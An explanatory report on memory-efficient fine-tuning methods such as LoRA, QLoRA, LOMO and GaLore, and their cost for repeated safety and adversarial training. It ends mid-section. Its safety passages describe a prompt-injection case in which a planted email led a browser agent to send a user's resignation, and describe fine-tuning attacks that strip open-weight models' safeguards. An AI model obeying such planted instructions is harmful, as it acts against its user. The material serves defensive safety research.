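# Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Repeated Safety and Adversarial Training of Large Models

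## What uses memory when a large model is fine-tuned, and why does this matter for safety work?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, adapt it to a particular field, and teach it which requests to decline. Memory-efficient fine-tuning methods do this with less memory on the accelerator, the chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) that runs the training computations. Without these methods, training a model takes at least eight times as much memory as its weights take up when it answers questions.

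The expense matters for safety work because safety work involves many runs. Developers fine-tune a model to teach it refusals, and again when somebody finds a new attack. Evaluators fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards hold. Yet researchers tested most of the memory methods on ordinary tasks, such as classifying sentences or solving school mathematics. This hardly affects the memory figures, because memory use depends on the model, the optimiser and the length of the texts, not on what the texts teach. But results on ordinary tasks are a much weaker guide to how a model will behave after safety training.

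### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by large matrices. The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Full fine-tuning updates all of them slightly at each training step.

A training step begins with the forward pass. The software splits a batch of example texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the model's layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, whose length is the width of the model, and each layer turns that list into a new one. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The loss is a single number computed from these scores, and it is high when the model gave little probability to the text the trainer wanted. If a training example pairs a request for a poison recipe with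 a refusal, the loss stays high as long as the refusal is improbable.

The backward pass runs next, from the loss down to the bottom layer. It computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A procedure called the optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights, and the next batch can start.

The backward pass needs values from the forward pass as well as the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W to get x = Wh, then applies a fixed function σ to x. By the chain rule, the gradient of W is the product of the error signal from the layers above, the slope σ′(x) and the input h (Liao, Tan and Monz, 2023, *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible*). Both x and h come from the forward pass, so the software normally keeps them in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. They are activations,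 which *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) defines as anything that the forward pass creates and the gradient computation needs.

The optimiser has a memory of its own. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every trained parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

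The optimiser then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v, so a weight with small but steady gradients still changes appreciably. It must keep the averages m and v from one step to the next, and these make up the optimiser state.

A fine-tuning run holds weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations in memory, though not all at full size at once. Memory profiles in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training across many GPUs, show that weights and optimiser state stay in memory throughout. Activations grow during the forward pass, then shrink during the backward pass as gradients build up.

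### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which appears often in this research, is a convenient example. It has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Training usually runs in mixed precision, using 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes, where they are faster, and 32-bit numbers for the update. A 32-bit master copy of the weights lets tiny updates add up. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are up to about one part in 128 apart, so rounding can erase a much smaller update.

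| Held in memory | Format | Bytes per parameter | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the two passes | 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total before activations | | 16 | 128 GB |

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading the memory load of training over many accelerators, set out a way to count the memory used. *SlideDP* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with most of the data kept in the host computer's memory, still uses that count. The weights the model computes with account for an eighth of the total.

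Other papers report different totals because they use different training recipes. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gradients in 32 bits for stability, which takes 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB for the same model. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* also describes a variant that keeps gradients in both formats, at 20 bytes per parameter. *MegaTrain* (2026), on training very large models with a single GPU, leaves out the master copy and starts from 12 bytes. To interpret a claim that a method halves memory, readers need to know which of these baselines it is measured against.

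*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that support this arithmetic, taken while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, an ordinary task. The 32-bit weights took 29.9 GiB and Adam's averages took 59.8 GiB, or 32 and 64 GB in decimal units. Peak memory reached 175.2 GiB. The 32-bit gradients account for about 30 GiB more, which leaves some 55 GiB for activations and everything else, even though the run used a technique for storing fewer activations.

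"Everything else" sometimes uses a significant amount of memory. Bekman and colleagues found that NVIDIA's basic GPU software takes about 1 GiB per GPU and that the library for communication between GPUs can take several more. Free memory also breaks up into pieces too small to use. As a result, a run may well crash even if the calculated memory use leaves 2 GB to spare.

### Activations depend on the data

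The 128 GB stay the same whatever the texts look like. Activation memory grows with the number of texts in the batch, their length in tokens, and the depth and width of the model. Korthikanti and colleagues added up every stored array in a standard transformer layer and arrived at

bytes per layer = s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s/h)

where s is the sequence length, b the batch size, h the width and a the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. The second term in the brackets comes from attention, which computes a score for every pair of tokens in every head. That term makes the total grow with the square of the sequence length.

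For the example model, with 32 heads and a single text of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 31 GB over all 32 layers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it gives 104 GB. Both numbers are rough because the formula describes an older layer design than Llama's. They are also higher than most current runs would show, because widely used attention software such as FlashAttention recomputes the pairwise scores instead of storing them. This removes the formula's second term and leaves about 9 GB and 18 GB. This is why *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes quadratic growth while Bekman and colleagues, using a set-up that needs less memory, plot a straight line.

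Even with linear growth, eight texts of 2,048 tokens each raise the 9 GB to 73 GB. The scores for the next token also use memory. The loss computation needs two 32-bit copies of them, and Bekman and colleagues calculate that one copy for a 16,000-token text takes nearly 8 GiB for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

### How large the models are now

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Newer chips hold more, but still far less than fine-tuning a large model requires. The figures below use the 16-byte count for a few open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and exclude activations.

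| Parameters | 16-bit weights alone | Full fine-tuning, before activations | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 1,920 GB | 24 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 6,480 GB | 81 |

The row for 120 billion corresponds roughly to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A university group with one H100 can run the 8-billion-parameter model with memory to spare, but cannot fully fine-tune it in the standard way. Fully fine-tuning a model of the size that most worries safety evaluators would take even more memory.

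### Why safety work repeats its runs

Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. Every new model version needs it, and an old version often needs it again after someone adapts it to a new job, because later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards even when the data are harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 randomly chosen everyday instructions, and the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

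Adversarial training puts attacks against the model into its training data, so that it learns to resist them. It is repeated because attackers change their methods. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this cycle for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. OpenAI trained a second model to invent such attacks. In one, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. When the attacking model finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and releases the new version. OpenAI expects to keep repeating this process, because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

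Some of these attacks steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI gives no memory figures, but when training on records that long, activations would presumably take up much more memory than the other uses described here.

In red-team fine-tuning, evaluators act as attackers and try to train a model's safeguards away or train dangerous skills into it. This matters most for open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can withdraw a faulty model it hosts itself, but nobody can recall downloaded copies; gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If that is right, a single failed attack proves little, and evaluators have to find out how much effort a successful one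 takes.

That calls for many attempts. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that, before releasing gpt-oss, the company trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using a different training environment for each. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method. *TamperBench* (2026), a public toolkit for such tests, covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, or 189 combinations, not counting different settings or repeated runs.

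### Four different costs

"More efficient" fine-tuning can mean a reduction in any of four quantities. Peak memory is the most memory a run uses at any moment, and it determines whether the run is possible on given hardware. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations. Elapsed time is how long the run takes. Storage is the disk space needed for the files the run saves. Papers on efficient training do not always distinguish between these quantities, and a method can lower one while raising another.

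Activation recomputation, also known as gradient checkpointing, is the standard example of saving memory by doing more computation. The software discards most activations during the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. In the example model with one text of 2,048 tokens, keeping only the input of each layer takes about half a gigabyte, plus working space for one layer at a time. Recomputation adds nearly a second forward pass. Since a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, total computation rises by about a third. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) gives figures of 30% more computation and over 80% less activation memory. Korthikanti and colleagues' own runs took 30–40% longer, while Hugging Face's *GPU*, a guide for users of the company's training library, puts the slowdown at about 20%.

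Training time does not always rise with the amount of computation, though. FlashAttention does extra arithmetic to recompute the attention scores, but it often finishes sooner because fetching stored numbers on a GPU tends to be slower than recomputing them. Hugging Face reports that repeatedly returning unused memory to the system slows training by about 10%, although the model does no additional arithmetic. A trainer can also process a batch of 64 texts in sixteen portions of four and add up the gradients before the update. Memory then has to hold activations for only four texts at a time, and the update still uses all 64, but the run usually takes longer because small portions leave part of the chip idle.

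Each full fine-tuning run of the example model produces a new 16 GB set of weights, so storing the results of 189 runs on models of that size would take about 3 TB. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, at 12 bytes per parameter (96 GB), because it includes Adam's averages. Adapters, of which LoRA is the best known, are small trainable modules added to a frozen model. They shrink the saved file to a small fraction of the size but reduce activation memory much less. When Liao and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on an ordinary reasoning task, every adapter-style method they tried updated under 1% of the parameters but still needed more than 75% of the activation memory of full fine-tuning.

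## How do adapters, compressed weights and smaller optimisers save memory?

In full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter example, gradients, the 32-bit master copy and Adam's averages take up 112 of the 128 GB. A run needs these only for the weights it changes, so adapter methods freeze the model and train a small addition to it. Other methods still update every weight but store less information about each one. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds of method comes from ordinary tasks, not from safety training.

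### LoRA

In *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. They measured simplicity by rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096. A change of rank 16 responds to only 16 combinations of the 4,096 input numbers and affects the output along only 16 directions.

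Any change of rank r is the product of two thin matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and computes with

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a constant. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together. W has 16.8 million. LoRA therefore trains 0.78% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would.

Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the first output is identical to the original model's. In the forward pass, each input x goes through W and, separately, through A and then B, and the software adds the two results. In the backward pass, the error signal still travels through the frozen W to reach the layers below, but the software computes gradients only for A and B, and Adam keeps averages only for those two.

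Only one of the factors can start at zero. If G is the gradient that W′ as a whole would receive, the two factors receive

gradient of B = (α/r)·G·Aᵀ
gradient of A = (α/r)·Bᵀ·G

If A and B were both zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never start. With A random and B at zero, B changes at the first step and A from the second. Starting from the original model's output seems to matter a good deal. When Liao and colleagues deliberately started RoBERTa, a small language model, with a non-zero BA, it did worse on four ordinary language tasks than a network with random weights.

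The factor α/r scales the correction. Dividing by r keeps the correction's size roughly stable when a trainer tries another rank, so the other settings need less adjustment. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, especially to the learning rate, which scales each update. If a trainer has to try several learning rates, the extra runs offset part of the saving.

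Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The weights alone take up almost exactly 350 GB at two bytes each, so nearly everything left in memory was the frozen model. *LoRAFusion* (2025) describes the same limit, with memory falling nearly eightfold, from 16 bytes per weight to 2 plus a small term for the adapter. Training GPT-3 also sped up, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in memory because LoRA skips only one of three roughly equal parts of the computation, calculating gradients for the large matrices. It still has to run the forward pass and propagate the error signal back through the model.

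After training, the trainer can add (α/r)BA to W, which gives a model of the original size and speed, or keep the adapter in a separate file and attach or remove it as needed. Rank-16 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B have 42 million parameters, or 84 MB in 16-bit numbers. Saving the adapters from 189 tampering runs on a model of that size would take 16 GB, plus one copy of the model, while saving 189 full models would take 3 TB.

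LoRA saves memory but restricts how the weights can change. The total change to a matrix never exceeds rank r, however long training lasts. LoRA also leaves activation memory largely unchanged, because computing the gradient of A still requires the layer's input x.

### Smaller adapters: (IA)³ and ReFT

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam et al., 2022) introduced (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations", an adapter that only rescales numbers the model already computes. It adds three trainable vectors to each layer. One multiplies the attention keys, which are used to match tokens, and another multiplies the values, which carry information between tokens. The third multiplies the inner activations of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. All three vectors start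 as ones, so (IA)³ also begins with the original model's output.

In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, (IA)³ trains one multiplier for each of the 1,024 key numbers, 1,024 value numbers and 14,336 inner activations, which makes 524,288 trainable parameters over 32 layers. The LoRA set-up above has 80 times as many. For a single task, the trainer can fold the vectors into the weights, since multiplying the output of a matrix W by a vector, element by element, is the same as multiplying each row of W by one number. Because it only rescales rows, (IA)³ can strengthen or weaken a feature the model already has, but it cannot mix features in new ways within a matrix.

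In tests with 20 to 70 training examples per dataset, (IA)³ was the only adapter method that beat full fine-tuning of T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. All of the tests were classification or multiple-choice tasks, which are rather different from learning to write free-text responses that refuse a request in some contexts and answer it in others.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, leaves the weights alone and edits hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token between layers. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it with a version called LoReFT, which replaces a hidden state h with

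h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix whose r rows have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, and W and b are a trainable matrix and vector (this W is not one of the model's weight matrices). Rh gives the hidden state's r coordinates along the rows of R. The formula replaces those coordinates with the learned values Wh + b and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The edit has no effect at the start of training only if W equals R and b is zero, so the starting point depends on how these values are initialised.

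LoReFT edits only selected layers and a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, it trained 0.026% of the parameters and averaged 86.6% on eight commonsense tests, against 80.8% for LoRA. On arithmetic, with the older LLaMA-7B, it averaged 42.6% against LoRA's 46.9%. *ReFT* attributes this to edits to the prompt losing influence over a long worked answer. If so, that would be a weakness for training a model whose harmful behaviour may appear only late in an answer, though the paper doesn't test this. LoReFT's edits also can't be merged into the model's weights, so every later use of the model needs a little extra computation.

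Neither method lowers peak memory much below LoRA's. For the example model, the rank-16 adapter and everything Adam needs for it take about 0.7 GB, while the frozen weights take 16 GB. Shrinking the adapter further can therefore save at most about 0.7 GB, and larger savings are available from the frozen weights.

### QLoRA: compressing the frozen model

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored the frozen weights with 4 bits each and trained ordinary 16-bit LoRA adapters on top of them. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the choice of those values matters.

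The software splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that all the weights lie between −1 and 1. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores the block's largest absolute value as a scaling constant. Small blocks stop one unusually large weight from squeezing the rest of the matrix into a few levels. 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), the format that Dettmers and colleagues designed, places the levels closer together near zero because the weights of trained networks follow a bell curve and most are small. For example, in a block whose largest absolute value is 0.08, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.625 after scaling. The nearest level is 0.563, and multiplying it by 0.08 gives a recovered weight of 0.045.

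Storing one 32-bit quantisation constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA reduces this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight by quantising the constants themselves to 8 bits, a step called double quantisation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this saves a little under 0.4 GB.

Because GPUs do not multiply in NF4, the software expands a layer's weights to 16 bits whenever the forward or backward pass reaches it, multiplies, and then discards the expanded copy. The error signal passes through the expanded weights to the adapters, and only the adapters receive gradients. QLoRA can also move optimiser state to the host computer's memory when a long text causes a spike in GPU memory use. Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB.

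Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits adds work at every layer and makes the model slightly different from the original before training begins. On very small models, the memory saving can also disappear. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), on recognising human activities from sensor data, reports that 4-bit storage cut the frozen weights from 10.06 to 6.22 MB but increased the space for expanded weights from 0.01 to 4.82 MB. QLoRA therefore used about 1 MB more than LoRA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest matrix inside a layer takes 117 MB when expanded, which is small compared with the saving of almost 12 GB.

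### Updating every weight with a smaller optimiser

Block-wise quantisation also works on Adam's two averages. An 8-bit optimiser stores each average in one byte instead of four, expands it for the update and compresses it again. In the example model, this shrinks the optimiser state of full fine-tuning from 64 to about 16 GB. Unlike QLoRA, which rounds its frozen weights once, an 8-bit optimiser rounds the averages at every step, so rounding errors can affect later updates.

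Trainers often combine the two techniques. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes doing this on a single GPU. With an adapter of 42 million parameters, storing the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits saves only a quarter of a gigabyte. The saving is substantial when the run updates the whole model.

LOMO (low-memory optimisation) eliminates the averages. *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2023) bases it on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight and stores nothing between updates. LOMO applies and discards each matrix's gradient as soon as the backward pass has computed it, so memory never holds more than one matrix's gradient.

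Lv and colleagues measured the memory needed to train LLaMA-7B with different optimisers, all with activation recomputation switched on. Adam needed 102.2 GB. Plain SGD needed 52.0 GB because it keeps no running averages. LOMO also dropped the 32-bit master copy of the weights and nearly all the gradients, which reduced the total to 14.6 GB, including 12.55 GB for the weights.

Discarding gradients early complicates a common safeguard. Trainers usually limit the overall size of the gradient so that one odd batch cannot damage the model, but computing this size requires the gradients of all the weights. LOMO can run one backward pass to measure it and a second to update the weights, which raises the computation per step by about two-thirds. It can instead cap each entry separately, but this changes the direction of the update. With a cap of 1.0, for example, (1.3, 0.8) becomes (1.0, 0.8).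 A trainer also cannot split a batch into portions and add up their gradients, because LOMO has already used and deleted the first portion's gradient when the second arrives.

Dropping Adam's running averages also affects performance. Lv and colleagues argued that SGD is good enough for fine-tuning because a large trained model is already in a smooth region of the loss, but they conceded that they couldn't guarantee this. *AdaLomo* (2023) traced the performance gap between LOMO and Adam mainly to the missing average of squared gradients. It restores an adaptive learning rate for each parameter while still discarding gradients early.

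GaLore, for gradient low-rank projection, keeps Adam but has it work on a compressed gradient. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, observed that gradients tend towards low rank during training even when the weight matrices do not. For a weight matrix with gradient G, one step goes as follows:

R = PᵀG
N = Adam's update computed from R
W ← W − η·P·N

P is a matrix of r columns that hold the strongest directions in a recent gradient, and η is the learning rate. The software finds these directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that takes a lot of computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 512, R has an eighth as many entries as G, and Adam's averages shrink by the same factor. Storing P uses some of the memory saved.

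The software recomputes P about every 200 steps. Between refreshes, W can change only within r directions, but each refresh can add new ones. At rank 512, eight of these periods are enough in principle for a full-rank change, which LoRA at rank 512 could never reach. Zhao and colleagues reported up to 65.5% less optimiser memory in pre-training, the initial training of a model from scratch. Their evidence on fine-tuning is more limited. On RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, GaLore averaged 85.89 on a set of language tests, against 85.61 for LoRA.

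GaLore discards the part of the gradient outside its current directions, and *Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's weaker results, compared with unrestricted training, to this loss. The backward pass also has to compute the full gradient before it can be compressed, as *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) points out. To save gradient memory too, GaLore must update one matrix at a time, as LOMO does. Adding up gradients over several portions of a batch requires separate storage for the compressed gradients, and *GaLore 2* (2025) lists this memory in addition to its total for the method.

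### The example model under each method

The table shows these methods applied to the 8-billion-parameter model. "Weights" includes the 32-bit master copy if a run keeps one. The master copy is there to accumulate small updates, so frozen weights don't need one. LoRA and QLoRA use rank 16 on every matrix in every layer, and GaLore uses rank 512.

| Method | Parameters updated | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total before activations |
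|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 8 billion | 48 GB | 16 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with 8-bit Adam | 8 billion | 48 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| GaLore, with master copy | 8 billion | 48 GB | 16 GB | 18 GB | 82 GB |
| GaLore, all in 16 bits, one matrix at a time | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 GB | 9 GB | 26 GB |
| LOMO | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 GB | none | 17 GB |
| LoRA | 42 million | 16.3 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.3 GB | 16.7 GB |
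| QLoRA | 42 million | 4.4 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.3 GB | 4.8 GB |

These values are calculated, and a few depend on choices that vary between programs. *LoSiA* (2025) notes that GaLore trains the output layer without compression. The table assumes the same for the token embeddings, which are equally large, and together the two account for almost half of GaLore's 18 GB. The QLoRA figure assumes 4-bit storage throughout, but common software leaves the embeddings and output layer in 16 bits, which adds about 1.6 GB. Dettmers and colleagues likewise give 5.0 GB for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, although 4.127 bits per weight would come to only 3.5 GB.

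Much of the saving in the leaner GaLore row and the LOMO row comes from leaving out the master copy. Full fine-tuning with Adam entirely in 16-bit numbers would take 64 GB rather than 128 GB, and Zhao and colleagues used this kind of baseline. But without a master copy, rounding can erase small updates.

LOMO updates every weight but needs hardly more memory than LoRA. LoRA's advantages over LOMO are that it uses Adam, saves only a small file and leaves the base model intact. Only QLoRA needs much less memory than the 16-bit model itself takes up, and its advantage grows with model size. At 4.127 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 36 GB and a 120-billion-parameter model takes 62 GB. Either fits on a single H100, whereas full fine-tuning would need 14 H100s for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. A 405-billion-parameter model would need three H100s with QLoRA and 81 with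 full fine-tuning. Activations take additional memory in every case. The formulas in *MISA* (2025) give LoRA and GaLore the same activation term.

### What measured comparisons add

In fine-tuning runs on reasoning and mathematics questions, *SparseLoRA* (2025) found that GaLore took slightly more memory than LoRA, although in theory it needs less. For a matrix of m by n weights and rank r, *GaLore 2* counts mn + mr + 2nr stored numbers for GaLore and mn + 3mr + 3nr for LoRA. At rank 16, the difference for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is only about 1%. These formulas also leave out the full gradient, and they compare the two methods at equal rank, whereas trainers typically run GaLore at a much higher rank.

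GaLore was also slower. A run took 1.58 times as long as a LoRA run, or 13.72 times as long with the periodic decompositions included. Zhao and colleagues had called the overhead of these decompositions minimal. Both accounts may be right for their own settings, because a decomposition takes the same time whether the training texts are long or short. It therefore adds little to the total time in pre-training, where batches are huge, but proportionally much more in the short fine-tuning runs that largely make up safety work.

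Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared more of the methods side by side in *RevFFN*. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on about 15,000 general instructions, using one 80 GB GPU, and tested the resulting models on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Peak memory | Texts per second | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 17.9 GB | 74.1 | 70.2% |
| LoRA | 18.2 GB | 75.4 | 71.5% |
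| LOMO | 42.2 GB | 17.3 | 74.6% |
| GaLore | 45.1 GB | 35.2 | 74.2% |
| Full fine-tuning with recomputation | 65.4 GB | 19.7 | 74.8% |

The ranking of the methods by memory use is plausible, but the reported gigabytes are doubtful. This model uses 2.7 billion parameters for any one token, but all of its roughly 14 billion have to be in memory. In 16-bit form they would take up about 29 GB, more than the paper reports for the whole LoRA run. The paper also states that each method used the largest batch that fitted into 80 GB, which is hard to reconcile with peaks of 18 GB. The table supports the calculation that (IA)³ saves almost no memory compared with LoRA. It also shows the methods that update every weight about three points ahead in mathematics, on one model and one dataset.

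Newer methods such as BAdam and HiFT save memory by updating only part of the model at a time, instead of by compressing. *ChunkFT* (2026) compares itself with both, alongside LoRA, LOMO and GaLore. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 218 million parameters, so updating a single layer adds about 3 GB of gradients, master copy and Adam averages to the 16 GB model. Ordinary Adam eventually updates every layer, but each layer stays unchanged for most of the run.

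## How can a model be trained without storing its intermediate results?

Adapters, 4-bit weights and smaller optimisers barely reduce activation memory. Liao and colleagues trained the 12-layer BERT-base on batches of 32 texts, each 512 tokens long. Activations took 15.0 GB in full fine-tuning and 13.0 GB with LoRA, although LoRA trained only 0.27% of the parameters. The model's weights took only 0.4 GB.

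Trainers can avoid storing most intermediate results by recomputing activations, training a separate side network, estimating gradients from forward passes alone, or using a network whose layers can run backwards. The experimental evidence comes from ordinary tasks and general text, not from safety training.

### Why frozen layers still need memory

Consider three layers that each compute x = Wh and then σ(x), with an adapter only in the first. By the chain rule, the error signal that reaches the output of the first layer is

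e · σ′(x₃)W₃ · σ′(x₂)W₂

where e is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's final output. W₂ and W₃ are frozen, so the trainer doesn't need their gradients, but the signal has to pass through both layers to reach the adapter. At each layer the software multiplies it by the slope σ′(x), and it can calculate that slope only if it still has x from the forward pass.

Freezing a weight matrix saves a little memory. The backward pass uses the matrix's input h only to compute the matrix's own gradient, so the software can discard h unless a LoRA adapter on the same matrix also uses it. Freezing saves less in attention because attention multiplies activations by one another, and the gradient of a product depends on both factors even when every weight is frozen.

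Backpropagation can stop at the lowest adapter, so leaving the bottom layers without adapters also saves memory. Liao and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model, after making its upper layers reversible. They always got lower scores than with full fine-tuning.

### Gradient checkpointing

The memory saved by gradient checkpointing depends on which activations the software keeps. In the textbook version, the software divides N layers into about √N groups, stores the input of each group, and recomputes one group at a time. Activation memory then grows with √N instead of N.

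For transformers, storing the input of every layer usually works just as well as storing fewer inputs, because a layer's internal activations are much larger than its input. In the 8-billion-parameter example model, with one text of 2,048 tokens, a layer's activations take about 285 MB, but its input takes only 17 MB. Storing all 32 inputs, plus working space for one layer, takes about 0.8 GB, compared with 9.1 GB for storing all activations. Grouping layers in pairs would halve the stored inputs but double the working space, so the total would stay about the same.

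The extra forward pass adds proportionally more computation with adapters than with full fine-tuning. LoRA's forward and backward passes take about equally long, so another forward pass adds about half to the computation, compared with a third in full fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues measured a similar increase on BERT-base, where checkpointing cut LoRA's activation memory from 13.0 to 2.6 GB and its speed from 52.7 to 36.1 texts per second, which is 46% more time per text. QLoRA with checkpointing processed only 8.7 texts per second, a slowdown they attribute to expanding the compressed weights.

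Checkpointing works on any existing model without changing what it computes, so it is the natural baseline for other techniques. A trainer can also spread a run's memory over more GPUs or move part of it to the host computer, but Liu and colleagues object that this often requires more hardware and slows training.

### Training a side network

Ladder side-tuning puts a small trainable network beside the frozen main model. At each level, the side network combines a hidden state from the main model with its own state and passes the result upwards. The error signal travels back down through the side network only, so the software can discard most of the main model's activations as soon as the forward pass has used them, without having to recompute them later.

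The side network receives the main model's intermediate results but cannot change them, and this seems to reduce accuracy. For the encoder of BART-large, a language model from 2019, Liao and colleagues report that ladder side-tuning used 6.1 GB for activations and averaged 82.1 on seven language tasks, while full fine-tuning used 9.6 GB and averaged 85.2. They also report that the side network needs preliminary training to imitate a larger model and that its training is unstable. Their method competes with side-tuning, so these criticisms deserve some caution.

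Unlike a LoRA adapter, a side network can't be merged into the main model's weights, and it has to run every time someone uses the model. If a developer taught refusals this way and released the weights, a user could remove the side network.

### Estimating gradients from forward passes

Zeroth-order training does away with the backward pass. The best-known version for language models is MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimisation. At each step, the software draws a random direction z, with one random number for every trained weight, and shifts all the weights slightly along z and then slightly the other way. It computes the loss L both times and updates the weights:

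g = [L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / 2ε
W ← W − η·g·z

Here ε is a small step, η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss along z. A forward pass needs each layer's activations only until the next layer has used them, so a training step takes hardly more memory than running the model. Storing z would take as much memory as the weights, but MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates z from it when needed.

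A single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (3, 1). If z is (1, −1), the slope along z is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimated gradient is (2, −2), which moves the second weight in the wrong direction. If z is (1, 1), the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (3, 1).

The noise grows with the number of weights. For d weights, a typical gradient estimate is about √d times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all the excess is noise. That factor is about 90,000 for 8 billion weights and 6,500 for the 42 million parameters of the rank-16 adapter. A trainer must therefore use a very small learning rate and many more steps. The slowdown is smaller than these factors suggest if the loss curves sharply along only a few directions, which is plausible for a model that has already been trained extensively. Even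 so, zeroth-order training mainly suits people who can run a model but lack the memory for a backward pass, and who can accept slow training.

### Reversible networks

A reversible network keeps exact gradients, apart from rounding, and recovers its activations by running its layers backwards. The usual design splits the hidden state into two streams, x₁ and x₂. In the form that Liao and colleagues use, a layer computes

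y₁ = λx₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = βx₂ + G(y₁)

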